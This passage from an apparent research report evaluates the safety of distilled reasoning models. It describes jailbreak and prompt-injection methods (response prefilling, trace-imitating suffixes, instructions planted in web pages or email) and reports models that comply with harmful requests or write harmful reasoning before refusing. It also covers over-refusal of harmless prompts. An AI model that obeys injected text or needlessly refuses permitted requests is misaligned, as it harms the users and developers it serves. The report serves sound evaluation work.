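The smallest pair accounts for more than half of the average reduction in harmful responses. Its baseline, a chat model specialised in mathematics, was the worst of the six baselines. The 14B and 32B baselines gave no harmful responses, and their students gave a few. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the Llama-8B student improved because DeepSeek's training data included Chinese text, which the original Llama model had seen little of. If so, the test partly measured how well a model reads Chinese.

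The paper calls all six baselines "base models", but only the Llama-70B baseline is a true parent. In that pair, the student was worse than its parent at identifying risk, but it refused slightly more often (55.1% against 52.5%) and gave half as many harmful responses. The published percentages fit a set of 463 open questions, so the number of harmful responses fell from 32 to 16.

### Why the size of the loss varies

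The results vary mostly because the teams tested different students. R1-Distill-Llama-70B lost 6.5 points on StrongREJECT, 6.9 on AirBench, 4.8 on MITRE and 4.9 on the Chinese risk questions. These losses, measured by three teams, are fairly consistent, with code-interpreter abuse as the big exception. The students that other teams distilled from Qwen chat models lost 46 to 58 points on StrongREJECT.

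The amount of training doesn't explain this difference. DeepSeek gave its students roughly a hundred times as many updates as s1.1 received, yet the 70B student kept far more of its refusals than s1.1 did. The model family doesn't explain it either. When Yong and Bach trained an 8B Llama chat model on the s1 data, its attack success rate was 81.7%, almost the same as s1.1-7B's. Size may help, but OpenThinker-32B refused only 9 percentage points more often than OpenThinker-7B.

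The content of the training data is a more plausible cause. DeepSeek's general examples probably included some refusals, whereas the s1 data consist of science, mathematics and puzzle problems. Training Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on the s1.1 data would test this explanation. A large loss would point to the data as the cause, while a small one would suggest that the model's size protects it.

The prompts also matter, because a test can reveal a loss of safety only where the parent behaves safely. Llama 3.3 refused 95.6% of the StrongREJECT prompts, so its student could lose up to 95.6 points on that test, but at most 4 on the phishing test.

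The tests also measure different things. These students recognise harmful requests more reliably than they refuse them. When Yong and Bach asked their reasoning models whether StrongREJECT prompts were safe, the models correctly called 95% to 99% of them unsafe. A model can therefore do well on a multiple-choice test of risk identification and still comply with most harmful requests. The open questions in the Chinese test covered only discrimination and "violation of values", a category that includes promoting terrorism, pornography and separatism, and had no separate category for hacking or fraud.

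Even results on the same benchmark may not match. Zhao and colleagues found that s1.1-32B failed to refuse 51% of StrongREJECT prompts, while every reasoning model in Yong and Bach's test had an attack success rate of at least 60%. A response that declines but includes one useful detail could count as a refusal in one study and as unsafe in the other. s1.1-32B also wrote about 2,700 tokens of reasoning per prompt in Zhao and colleagues' test, whereas Yong and Bach stopped their models at 500. The prompts may also have differed, since the percentages that Zhao and colleagues report fit 480 responses, not the 313 prompts that Yong and Bach used.

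### How much help the unsafe answers give

A vague hint and a working plan count equally toward an attack success rate. To compare severity without the effect of the student complying more often, Zhou and colleagues used only the AirBench requests that both parent and student had answered unsafely. Two reward models rated the helpfulness of each answer, and the student's answers scored higher overall. Zhou and colleagues describe the student's answers as more detailed and better structured.

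Reward models may partly reward length and tidy formatting, so highly rated advice may not work. The phishing test provides a second measure, in which a grader scored each model's social skills from 0 to 5. A higher score means a more dangerous attacker.

| Skill | Parent | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | 2.12 | 2.31 |
| Building rapport | 1.09 | 1.68 |
| Argumentation | 1.63 | 1.91 |
| Average | 1.61 | 1.96 |

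The student scored higher on all three skills, most clearly on rapport. But the grader was Llama 3.3, the parent model, so it was scoring its own answers as well as the student's. A grader from an unrelated model family would be better. For technical requests, an expert could also check whether the instructions in a sample of answers are correct.

Testers can combine frequency and severity by averaging the severity score over all prompts, counting safe responses as zero. Suppose a parent answers 5% of harmful prompts with an average severity of 2, and its student answers 50% with an average severity of 3. The average over all prompts increases fifteenfold, from 0.1 to 1.5, while the attack success rate increases tenfold.

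### Unsafe traces behind safe answers

Zhou and colleagues also judged the 70B student's traces, using the same instructions to the judge as for its answers.

| Test | Safe answers | Safe traces |
|---|---|---|
| AirBench | 46.0% | 40.4% |
| MITRE | 22.3% | 20.2% |
| Code interpreter | 43.2% | 35.0% |

The 5.6-point gap on AirBench means that the student gave a safe answer after an unsafe trace for at least 319 requests. In the worst cases, it generated harmful material before flagging the problem. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a user asks how to break into the United Nations' networks. The trace covers phishing emails and compromised suppliers before stating that this is illegal, and the answer is a one-line refusal.

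In milder cases, the reasoning trace includes an early warning of the danger and a search for a safer way to help. When asked how to reword articles to get past plagiarism checkers, the model generated a trace about legitimate paraphrasing and then a guide to citing sources. The judge marked the trace as less safe than the answer, though the trace contains little that would help someone cheat. Some of the 5.6 points therefore reflect such strict judging.

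A developer might hope to catch unsafe answers by blocking them whenever the reasoning trace looks unsafe. Zhao and colleagues' results for the 70B student on disguised harmful requests show how well this would work.

| | Safe answer | Unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe trace** | 11.2% | 8.5% |
| **Unsafe trace** | 17.1% | 63.3% |

Blocking every answer that follows an unsafe trace would stop 88% of the unsafe answers. It would also block 60% of the safe ones, most of which may be refusals that users wouldn't miss. But when the trace was safe, the answer was still unsafe 43% of the time, so a safe trace is weak evidence of a safe answer.

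### Refusing harmless requests

Zhou and colleagues tested whether distillation simply makes models more willing to help, in which case over-refusal should fall as attack success rises. They used the 250 harmless prompts in the XSTest benchmark, which only sound dangerous. The parent fully complied with 96.8% of them and the student with 94.8%. The parent refused 6 prompts outright and the student refused 11, while each partially refused 2.

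Five extra refusals could easily be chance. The result rules out a large benefit, but a large benefit was impossible because the parent already answered almost everything. On this evidence, the 70B student became less safe without becoming noticeably more useful on borderline requests.

The remaining refusals are odd. Both models did worst on questions about the private lives of fictional people. When asked about Harry Potter's criminal history, the student replied that it had no access to internal company information. Each XSTest category is small, so testers should read these failures individually before drawing conclusions from a category's percentage.

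### Toxicity

A model can decline to help with crimes and still write offensive text. When Kini and colleagues had models continue provocative openings, the average Perspective toxicity score was 17.7 for the chat models and 20.3 for the R1 students. The gap almost disappears when the baselines are matched.

| Student | Neutral instructions | Told to be offensive | Told not to be offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
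| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 11.9 → 23.3 | 27.5 → 36.4 | 10.5 → 18.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 32.6 → 15.7 | 57.4 → 46.4 | 27.6 → 10.8 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 8.1 → 19.7 | 8.1 → 50.1 | 6.3 → 12.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 27.4 → 22.4 | 57.7 → 47.7 | 18.0 → 13.5 |
| s1.1-1.5B | 11.9 → 40.4 | 27.5 → 43.3 | 10.5 → 41.3 |
| s1.1-7B | 32.6 → 41.2 | 57.4 → 47.2 | 27.6 → 40.5 |
| s1.1-14B | 27.4 → 44.3 | 57.7 → 57.0 | 18.0 → 40.9 |

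Under neutral instructions, two R1 students are more toxic than their chat-model siblings and two are less. The students score between 16 and 23 and the siblings between 8 and 33, so most of the variation between pairs comes from the siblings. The students all learned from the same 800,000 examples, so similar scores make sense.

Even when told to be offensive, Meta's 8B Llama chat model scored about 8, while the 8B Llama student scored 50. Someone who replaces the chat model with the student therefore loses a strong protection against hostile instructions. DeepSeek didn't remove that protection, because the student's parent never had it.

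The s1.1 models give clearer evidence of damage because they are compared with their actual parents. All three became more toxic under neutral instructions. When the instructions forbade offensive text, they scored about 41 for toxicity, while their parents scored between 10 and 28.

The s1.1 figures may overstate how offensive the model's responses are, because Perspective scores all the text it receives. A response that quotes the offensive opening to discuss it can score high without adding anything offensive. Before anyone relies on the figures, someone should read a sample of high-scoring responses to see how often this happens.

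### Stereotyping and discrimination

In Kini and colleagues' stereotyping test, models say whether they agree with prejudiced statements about groups of people. Under neutral instructions, the chat models gave stereotyped responses 4.9% of the time on average, compared with 10.5% for the R1 students.

Nearly all of that increase comes from the smallest student, whose rate was 39% against its sibling's 16%. In the other three pairs, the rate changed by at most one point. A 1.5B model may agree with almost anything, so a tester should add plainly false statements that have nothing to do with people. If the student agrees with those too, the problem is agreeableness rather than prejudice.

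The results differed under other system prompts. When the prompt told the models to ignore content policies, all four students gave stereotyped responses more often than their siblings, by 1 to 19 percentage points. When it told them to hate a particular group, the 8B Llama student gave stereotyped responses 22% of the time, compared with 79% for its sibling. The 14B student's rate was also lower than its sibling's, at 54% against 65%.

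Kini and colleagues tested s1.1 models at four sizes. Under neutral instructions, each model's stereotyping rate stayed within two points of its parent's. Under instructions to ignore policy, the 14B model's rate rose from 0% to 9.7%. So when models were compared with their true parents, distillation had little effect on stereotyping unless the instructions encouraged it.

The Chinese test is less reassuring. In all six pairs, the student was less accurate than its baseline on Zhang and colleagues' multiple-choice questions about discrimination, by between 2 and 25 points. The 70B student, whose baseline is its true parent, scored 62.2% against the parent's 76.5%. The percentages are consistent with a set of 460 questions, and if that is the number, the 95% interval for the drop is about 8 to 20 points. This student also refused fewer of the open questions about discrimination than its parent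 (19.8% against 25.9%), but its share of harmful responses to them was slightly lower (2.0% against 2.5%).

The same student was 11 points safer than its parent on AirBench's hate and toxicity requests, which are in English. These findings are compatible because identifying discrimination in a multiple-choice question is a different task from declining to write something hateful. The difference in language could also matter. Running both tasks in both languages would separate the effects of task and language.

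### Moral judgement

Kini and colleagues' audit included short moral scenarios, which are harmless questions. The students distilled from R1 refused 32% of them, compared with 0.5% for the chat models.

The reported accuracy fell less, from 59.1% to 52.5%, but it covers only the scenarios each model answered. The counts below cover all 1,000 scenarios and are calculated from the published accuracy and refusal rates.

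| Student | Refusals: chat model → student | Correct verdicts: chat model → student |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0 → 498 | 680 → 335 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0 → 157 | 703 → 491 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 11 → 411 | 261 → 162 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 15 → 214 | 481 → 452 |

Counted this way, the chat models average 531 correct verdicts and the students 360. The students' lower count comes mostly from missing answers, since on the scenarios they answered they were about as accurate as the chat models, at 52.5% against 53.4%. The Llama scores also look suspicious, because guessing between "wrong" and "not wrong" should give about 50% unless one verdict is much more common than the other.

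Many of the students' "refusals" seem to be responses that never reached a verdict in the required form, rather than signs of moral caution. Instructions to ignore human morality should make a cautious model refuse more often, but the students' refusal rate fell to 21%. On long scenarios it rose to 74%. Adding five worked examples to the short scenarios raised it to 57%, which fits DeepSeek's warning that examples make R1 perform worse.

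A tester can sort the unanswered cases into explicit refusals, verdicts in the wrong format and responses that ran out of tokens. Only explicit refusals should count towards an over-refusal rate.

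## Testing resistance to jailbreaks and prompt injection

A *jailbreak* is a prompt written to get a model to do something it would normally refuse. Common types include role-play, disguised or encoded requests, and strings of characters found by automated search.

In *prompt injection*, an attacker tries to override instructions that someone else gave the model, such as a shop's instruction that its customer-service model never reveal a discount code. The injection is *direct* if the attacker types it into the chat, and *indirect* if the attacker plants it in a web page, email or document that the model reads while working for the victim.

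Researchers use the terms "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" loosely. Li and colleagues list "prompt injection" among the most effective jailbreak methods, but their examples are jailbreaks that dictate the form of the model's answer. It helps to check what each test contains before comparing results.

### Measuring what the attack adds

A model that already complies with most harmful requests leaves an attack little to add. Its attack success rate under a jailbreak will be high, but mostly for reasons that have nothing to do with the jailbreak. To separate the two, testers need to run the same harmful requests with and without the attack. Suppose they do this with 200 requests:

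| | Unsafe without attack | Unsafe under attack | Rise | Refusals broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 10 (5%) | 90 (45%) | 40 points | 80 of 190 (42%) |
| Student | 120 (60%) | 160 (80%) | 20 points | 40 of 80 (50%) |

The student's rate of unsafe responses was higher than its parent's both with and without the attack, but the attack raised that rate by only half as much. Reporting only the increase would make the student look more robust. The last column corrects for this by counting only the requests that each model handled safely without the attack, and on those requests the attack succeeded slightly more often against the student.

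The example assumes that every request answered unsafely without the attack was also answered unsafely with it. In practice, an elaborate disguise can confuse a small model into writing nonsense, which a judge marks as safe. The tester should therefore count the individual requests that the model refused without the attack but answered unsafely with it, instead of subtracting totals. Some refusals would also break on a second try without the attack, and the tester can see how many by repeating that condition.

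The toxicity test by Kini and colleagues shows the problem in real data. When the system prompt told models to be offensive, toxicity scores rose by 16, 25 and 30 points for the three Qwen chat models, but by only 3, 6 and 13 for the s1.1 models trained from them. The s1.1 scores rose less because they were already above 40 under neutral instructions, not because the models had become harder to manipulate.

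Resistance to one attack is also a poor guide to resistance to another. The 8B Llama chat model resisted instructions to be offensive far better than the R1 student did, but it followed instructions to hate a particular group far more often. This is a good reason not to average such results into a single robustness score.

### Two opposite results for the 70B student

Zhou and colleagues ran 810 jailbreak prompts from the WildGuard collection on the 70B Llama student and its true parent. The attacks succeeded 74.6% of the time against the student and 82.1% against the parent. The unpaired 95% interval for the difference is 3.6 to 11.5 points, so the student's advantage is probably real, but it is modest. Both models were more vulnerable than OpenAI's o3-mini, which failed on 56.6% of the prompts.

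The result depends on scoring only the answers. When Zhou and colleagues judged the student's reasoning traces on the same collection, only 15.3% were safe. If a response counted as unsafe whenever its reasoning or its answer was unsafe, the student's unsafe rate would be at least 84.7%, slightly above its parent's.

Li and colleagues do count both parts, and their results are very different. They took the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard test set, and appended text that encourages compliance. The attacks succeeded 58.6% of the time against the 70B student and 7.9% of the time against the model the researchers took to be its parent.

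Several differences between the tests could explain why one shows a small improvement and the other a collapse:

- **Room to get worse.** The parent failed on 82% of the WildGuard prompts, so the student could do at most 18 points worse. On AdvBench it could do 92 points worse.
- **Traces.** Some of the 58.6% may be harmless answers after unsafe traces, which the chat model doesn't write.
- **Type of attack.** The text that Li and colleagues added imitates the opening of a reasoning trace. A student that has trained on 800,000 examples, most of them with such traces, may be unusually ready to continue it.
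- **Baseline.** Li and colleagues compared the student with Llama 3.1 instead of Llama 3.3.

The third explanation is the most interesting because distillation itself would be creating the weakness. A tester could check it by appending two texts that are equally long and urge compliance equally strongly, but only one of which imitates a reasoning trace. If the imitation raises the student's compliance rate much more than the other text does, and the parent shows no such difference, the format of the training data is probably responsible.

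Neither experiment shows how much the attacks raised this student's rate of harmful responses. Zhou and colleagues took their plain requests from a different collection than their attack prompts, and Li and colleagues report the student's AdvBench rate without the added text only as a bar in a chart. The student refused 89% of plain StrongREJECT requests in the test by Zhao and colleagues, which suggests that attacks raise the rate a great deal, but this comparison spans different prompts and judges.

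### The Qwen3-8B student

The May 2025 student looks better in the same study, where Li and colleagues compared it with its instruct sibling, Qwen3-8B, on SorryBench. Many of the prompts already contain a jailbreak, so even the condition with no added text includes attacks.

| Condition | Qwen3-8B, answer unsafe | Student, answer unsafe | Qwen3-8B, answer or trace unsafe | Student, answer or trace unsafe |
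|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added text | 11.5% | – | 15.6% | – |
| Text at the end of the user's message | 12.6% | 7.5% | 16.1% | 9.0% |
| Text at the start of the model's response | 17.8% | 22.5% | 36.5% | 37.3% |

With the text at the end of the user's message, the student's overall rate is 9.0% and the sibling's is 16.1%. This gap is weak evidence that the student resists the added text better, because the text barely raised the sibling's rate, which was 15.6% without it. The student may instead be better at handling SorryBench's own disguised requests.

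When the attacker moves the same text to the start of the model's response, the student loses its safety advantage over its sibling. The overall rates are almost equal, but the student's rate of unsafe answers is 4.7 points higher.

If a student model can be downloaded, the second position deserves at least as much attention, because anyone who runs the model on their own machine can write the beginning of its response without a filter blocking them. A company that serves the model only through a chat window can prevent this, so the first position is more relevant for that company.

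Li and colleagues rank the models distilled from R1 among the three most vulnerable of the 13 model families they tested. For each test set, the ranking uses each model's worst result across the kinds of added text, so it mostly reflects how models behave when an attacker controls the start of the response. It would be a poor guide to how often an ordinary chat user succeeds with a jailbreak.

### A jailbreak test without the jailbreak

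Kini and colleagues describe the HADES prompts as adversarial. Chat models scored 80% for safety on these prompts, while models distilled from R1 scored 20%. A reader might conclude that distillation had destroyed the models' resistance to attack.

In *Images are Achilles' Heel of Alignment*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2024) created HADES, an attack on models that accept images as well as text. They wrote 750 harmful requests about violence, financial crime, privacy violations, self-harm and animal abuse. HADES moves the harmful part of each request from the text into an image, because the models had learned to refuse harmful text but not harmful images.

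Their results for LLaVA-1.5, an open model that accepts images, show how much of the attack is in the picture:

| Input | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Harmful text alone | 26.1% |
| Harmful text with a blank image | 54.1% |
| Harmful text with a related harmful image | 68.1% |
| Full HADES attack | 90.3% |

Kini and colleagues audited models that read only text. They mention no images, and their sample prompts are plain harmful questions, so the test appears to match the first row and measures ordinary refusal. The fall from 80% to 20% therefore belongs with the results for plain requests and doesn't measure the added effect of a jailbreak.

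The source of the prompts is also slightly unclear. Some samples concern malware, which isn't one of the five HADES topics, though it could come under privacy violations.

A tester could still use the 750 requests to test the robustness of text models. The tester would send each request as it is, then inside several text-based jailbreaks, and report the refusals each jailbreak overcame.

### Prompt injection

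There is less evidence on prompt injection, but it is more consistent with a loss of resistance. Zhou and colleagues tested the parent and the 70B student on 251 cases from CyberSecEval in which an attacker tries to make the model break its developer's instructions. The attacks succeeded in 25.1% of cases against the parent and 39.0% against the student.

The published percentages are precise enough to recover the number of successful attacks in each group:

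| Group | Cases | Parent | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | 196 | 31 | 66 |
| Indirect injection | 55 | 32 | 32 |
| **All cases** | **251** | **63** | **98** |
| Security cases | 180 | 61 | 85 |
| Logic cases | 71 | 2 | 13 |

The last two rows divide the same 251 cases by the effect of a successful attack. In security cases the attack causes a breach, such as revealing a secret, while in logic cases it only makes the model depart from its assigned task.

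All 35 additional successes came from direct injection, where the success rate rose from 15.8% to 33.7% (unpaired 95% interval for the rise: 9.5 to 26.2 points). Indirect injection succeeded 58.2% of the time against both models, but with only 55 cases the true difference could be as large as 18 points in either direction. The equal rates therefore don't show that the student is as safe as its parent when it reads web pages or email.

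The rise covers both kinds of consequence, with 24 of the additional successes in security cases and 11 in logic cases. The paper's table obscures the increase in security cases because it gives the parent's success rate there as 58.18%. That would mean about 105 successful attacks, but the parent had only 63 in total. The number matches the parent's indirect rate in the same table, so it is probably a copying error. The correct figure is about 33.9%.

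Zhou and colleagues interpret the direct results as a greater tendency to comply with what the user asks. But the students may simply tend to ignore system prompts, which DeepSeek advises against using with those it released in January. Injection tests usually put the developer's instructions in a system prompt, so a student with this tendency would break the developer's rules whether or not anyone attacked it.

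A control run can separate these explanations. The tester keeps the system prompt but replaces the injection with an ordinary message that gives the model a chance to break the rule by accident. The rate of violations in this run is the no-attack rate for injection. If the student's rate is already high, moving the developer's instructions into the user's message may be enough to fix the problem, and the tester can then repeat the test.

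For indirect injection, the tester should also record whether the model completed the user's original task. Otherwise, a weak student that neither follows the planted instruction nor summarises the document as asked could get a perfect robustness score.

### Does reasoning help a model resist attacks?

Reasoning could make a model either more or less resistant to jailbreaks and prompt injection. The model can detect that a request is a trick before it answers, but it also writes a long text that an attacker can influence, and it can reason its way into complying.

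*Weakest Link in the Chain* (Krishna, Rastogi and Galinkin, 2025) compared three reasoning models with three chat models from the same families. It used garak, an automated security-testing tool, to run 35 sets of attack prompts in seven classes. On average, attacks succeeded 42.5% of the time against the reasoning models and 45.5% against the chat models, but there were large differences within these averages, some favoring the reasoning models and others the chat models.

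| Class of attack | Sets of prompts | Chat models | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks refined by automated search | 1 | 30.8% | 63.0% |
| Appended strings of characters | 1 | 7.7% | 29.9% |
| Role-play | 17 | 37.6% | 41.5% |
| Terminal control codes | 2 | 49.4% | 53.2% |
| Prompt injection | 6 | 67.4% | 58.2% |
| Requests for malware | 4 | 84.4% | 65.5% |
| Malicious web scripts | 4 | 33.1% | 4.4% |

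If each class counts equally, the order reverses, with 45.1% for the reasoning models and 44.4% for the chat models. The overall average therefore depends on how many prompt sets garak has for each class, so it can't show whether reasoning helps. The malware requests also test refusal more than resistance to attack.

Each of the two largest increases comes from a single set of prompts. For the automated search, the percentages are consistent with only 27 responses per model. Attack success rose from 40.7% to 81.5% between the Qwen models and from 3.7% for DeepSeek-V3 to 81.5% for R1, but fell from 48.1% to 25.9% between the Llama models.

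The pairs are also not closely matched. The Qwen chat model specialises in code, while the Llama pair consists of a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta and a 49-billion-parameter one from Nvidia. None of the reasoning models was distilled from R1. Krishna and colleagues provide good evidence that the class of attack matters, but only weak evidence about reasoning itself.

Models whose reasoning can be switched on and off offer a cleaner comparison, because the parameters stay the same. Li and colleagues tested ten of them. On prompts without added jailbreak text, reasoning usually made the models somewhat less safe, partly because unsafe content could also appear in the reasoning trace. On test sets with many jailbreaks, reasoning improved the safety of OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models, Seed-OSS and GLM-4.5-Air, but made most of the Qwen3 models less safe.

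Reasoning helped most consistently when the attacker had written the start of the response. Under this attack, GPT-OSS-120B gave no unsafe responses to AdvBench with reasoning on, but 35.2% of its responses were unsafe with reasoning off. Averaged over all the models in the study, including some that only reason or only answer directly, the reasoning condition was 5.8 points safer under the strongest version of the attack.

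Examples in the paper suggest that models differ because only some use the reasoning trace to check whether they should help. After a malicious opening, GPT-OSS-20B compared the request with OpenAI's content policy in its trace and concluded that it had to refuse. Qwen3-14B continued along the harmful line for several steps before it mentioned the danger, though it still refused in its final answer.

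Zhou and colleagues saw the same dependence in R1. It generally refused when its trace reached the conclusion that a request was unsafe, and complied otherwise. They found three kinds of failure under jailbreaks: the trace never mentioned safety; the trace mentioned it, but the disguise led R1 to classify the request as acceptable; or R1 correctly identified the danger, then went back to working on the request.

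The most reasonable interpretation is that a reasoning trace gives a model a chance to notice an attack, and that training determines whether the model uses that chance. This puts most distilled students at a disadvantage, because their training traces are mostly about mathematics and code, where the right response to a difficult request is to keep trying until something works.

For a particular student, three measurements would show which story applies:

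1. The share of refusals broken by each attack, with reasoning on and with an empty trace.
2. The share of traces under attack that identify the request as harmful.
3. The refusal rate after such a trace.

If the second number is low, the student doesn't notice attacks. If the second is high but the third is low, the student notices attacks and complies anyway, which calls for different training.

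### Irrelevant text in a problem

Robustness also matters when there is no attacker. Real questions come with forwarded emails, small talk and irrelevant numbers, and a student model that solves clean competition problems may fail when a stray sentence appears in one. An attacker could also exploit this weakness.

The test is easy to build. Testers take problems with known answers, add a sentence or two that can't change those answers, and count how many problems the model solved before but now gets wrong. Someone should read the altered problems first, since a carelessly chosen sentence can make a problem ambiguous.

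The comparison has two traps. The student usually solves more problems than its parent, including difficult ones that it only just gets right, and these break easily. To avoid penalising it for that, the tester should use only problems that both models solved. And because both models sample their answers, each will fail some of those problems on a second attempt even if nothing has changed. Here is an invented example with 300 problems that both models solved the first time:

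| | Solved again, unchanged | Solved with irrelevant text | Loss due to the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 285 | 270 | 15 (5 points) |
| Student | 288 | 243 | 45 (15 points) |

The repeat run gives a better estimate, which is that the student is three times as fragile as its parent. Without that run, the losses would appear to be 30 for the parent and 57 for the student, and the student would seem only about twice as fragile.

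It helps to try several kinds of irrelevant text, because a remark about the weather may cause different errors from a spare number in a word problem. Testers should also record the length of each response, because irrelevant text may cause a student model to keep reasoning until it runs out of tokens. That counts as a wrong answer but needs a different fix from a miscalculation.

*How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) tests distractions placed in the reasoning trace instead of the problem. It reports that short irrelevant passages often disrupted larger models more than smaller ones. The same pattern appeared when the user asked something harmless and the inserted passage was a harmful question with a short jailbreak. The smallest model in each family was the most likely to stay on the original question and the least likely to produce harmful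 content.

This goes against the usual expectation that bigger models are more robust. Many testers can run only the small students, but a good result for the 1.5B student does not justify skipping the test on the 32B.

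## Testing privacy: personal data in the prompt and memorised training data

"Privacy" covers at least three properties of a language model, and a student can do better than its parent on one and worse on another.

| Question | Test | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model disclose personal data from its prompt? | Put personal data in the prompt, then ask for it | The answer contains data that the model should have withheld |
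| Does the trace expose data that the answer withholds? | Use the same prompts, but judge the trace separately | The data appears in the trace only |
| Can someone recover training data? | Start a training example and let the model continue, or measure how probable the model finds the example | The model completes the example word for word, or the measurement shows that the example was in the training data |

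The first two concern data the model receives while running, and the third concerns data used in training, perhaps years earlier and perhaps only for the teacher.

### Repeating personal data from the prompt

Kini and colleagues tested privacy with prompts from DecodingTrust, an older test suite. The prompts were built around the published emails of Enron, a failed US energy company. Each prompt lists one kind of personal data for five people, such as their phone numbers, and then asks for one person's. There are nine kinds, including passwords and credit card numbers, and the published percentages are consistent with 200 prompts for each.

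The prompts come in three versions. The first contains only the data and the question. The second adds three examples of the assistant giving out other people's data, and the third instead adds three examples of it refusing. The table shows how often the answer disclosed the data, with the chat model on the left of each arrow and the reasoning model on the right.

| Reasoning model | No examples | Examples of disclosing | Examples of refusing |
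|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 97.2% → 70.7% | 96.3% → 40.0% | 42.2% → 4.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 76.6% → 88.7% | 95.7% → 48.6% | 9.9% → 12.1% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 84.1% → 83.7% | 97.4% → 39.6% | 17.0% → 2.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 83.4% → 82.7% | 96.8% → 70.6% | 42.7% → 1.7% |
| s1.1-1.5B | 97.2% → 95.0% | 96.3% → 77.6% | 42.2% → 88.0% |
| s1.1-7B | 76.6% → 97.7% | 95.7% → 88.3% | 9.9% → 84.7% |
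| s1.1-14B | 83.4% → 97.3% | 96.8% → 98.6% | 42.7% → 75.5% |

The R1 students leaked less often than the chat models. After examples of refusing, they leaked 5.1% of the time on average, compared with 22.4% for the chat models. After examples of disclosing, the averages were 49.7% and 96.5%. The 22.4% average includes a Qwen3 chat model that never leaked after examples of refusing and has no R1 student in the audit. Without that model, the chat average rises to 27.9%, so the students' advantage after examples of refusing is slightly larger than the paper reports.

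The s1.1 models went the other way. After three examples of refusing, they still leaked 82.7% of the time, while their parents leaked 31.6%.

This explains why the paper's abstract lists "contextual privacy leakage" among the regressions while its section on distillation calls the distilled models the strongest group on privacy. The headline chart shows a privacy score falling from 77.6% to 17.3%, but only for the s1.1 models. The chart uses different groups of reasoning models for different dimensions, and for privacy it uses the group with the worst result. Both statements are correct for the models they describe. But the s1.1 models also learned from R1's traces, so the audit doesn't show that distillation protects privacy. Only the s1.1 rows compare a student with its true parent, and they show a large loss of privacy.

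### Could refusals explain the R1 students' lower leak rate?

A model that refused every prompt would get a perfect score here, because none of the prompts contain a request it should answer. The published refusal rates show whether the R1 students came close to refusing everything. The figures below are averages over the four students and their four siblings, and are based on the assumption that no response counted as both a leak and a refusal.

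| Condition | Models | Leaked | Refused | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | Siblings | 85.3% | 0.5% | 14.1% |
| | Students | 81.5% | 0.8% | 17.7% |
| Examples of disclosing | Siblings | 96.6% | 0.0% | 3.4% |
| | Students | 49.7% | 14.6% | 35.7% |
| Examples of refusing | Siblings | 27.9% | 69.8% | 2.3% |
| | Students | 5.1% | 85.5% | 9.3% |

Without examples, the students refused less than 1% of the time and leaked about as often as their siblings. After they were shown examples of refusing, extra refusals could account for roughly two thirds of the improvement. A user would want a model that follows demonstrated rules to refuse more after such examples.

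The result after examples of disclosing is harder to interpret. Refusals rose by less than 15 points while leaks fell by 47, so refusals explain at most a third of the fall. Most of the rest comes from responses that neither disclosed the data nor refused. These could contain a wrong number, an unfinished trace or an answer to a different question, and the paper doesn't separate these cases.

The examples were also meant to encourage disclosure. They did so for the siblings, but in all four students they reduced it, from 81.5% to 49.7% on average. The examples seem to have confused the students rather than made them more cautious, which fits DeepSeek's finding that worked examples make R1 perform worse. The 14B student is the exception, because refusals could explain most of its drop in disclosure.

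To tell whether a student is protecting privacy or has been confused by the examples, a tester can read the responses in the "neither" column and add harmless requests in the same format, such as asking for someone's job title. Only a student that is protecting privacy will answer the harmless requests correctly.

### Deciding what to share

Whether a disclosure is wrong depends on who receives the data. An assistant should give a patient's age when booking a doctor's appointment, but not when booking a restaurant table. *Leaky Thoughts* (Green, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tests this judgement with 4,160 questions, each asking the model to share one piece of data. The questions cover 20 invented user profiles, each with 26 pieces of data, in eight situations.

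They report *utility*, the share of appropriate data that the model gave out, and *privacy*, the share of cases without an improper disclosure. A model that refuses everything gets full marks for privacy and none for utility, so the two scores together reveal blanket refusal, which the Enron test misses.

In a second test, models worked as agents on simulated shopping, discussion and programming websites, and a language model checked their actions for private data.

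| Reasoning model | Utility, single questions | Privacy, single questions | Privacy as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 60% → 85% | 98% → 89% | 94% → 95% |
| s1-32B | 55% → 77% | 95% → 86% | 88% → 91% |
| s1.1-32B | 55% → 86% | 95% → 68% | 88% → 91% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 77% → 85% | 64% → 72% | 73% → 84% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 68% → 82% | 90% → 88% | 78% → 89% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 55% → 76% | 95% → 92% | 88% → 89% |

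The first three rows compare a student with its true parent. In each, the student disclosed more data that it should have withheld, but also far more of the data that the task required. The 70B parent withheld 40% of the required data, so its excellent privacy score came partly from being unhelpful. The parent is still the better choice for someone who needs a strict assistant, but the student isn't simply worse at judging when to disclose data.

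The agent test shows no loss of privacy. However, none of the chat models in the table completed more than 24% of the test's tasks, and an agent that gets stuck early has few chances to leak anything. Testers should report privacy separately for the tasks that both models completed.

The two s1 rows nearly isolate the effect of the teacher, since the main difference between the models is that Gemini wrote the traces for s1 and R1 wrote those for s1.1. The rate of improper disclosures was 14% for s1 and 32% for s1.1. None of the training questions involved personal data, so the way a teacher writes about mathematics and science seems to affect how its student handles someone's medical history. A second training run of each model would show how much of the gap is due to chance.

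### Personal data in the trace

A parent that answers directly produces no reasoning trace, so any personal data in the student's trace is a new exposure, even if the student's answers reveal no more than its parent's. A company that hides traces from users may still store them in its logs.

Green and colleagues told the reasoning models to replace personal data in their traces with placeholders. The instruction had almost no effect.

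| Model | Traces with a placeholder | Traces with personal data |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.4% | 49.5% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.5% | 51.9% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 0.4% | 52.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 0.2% | 53.7% |
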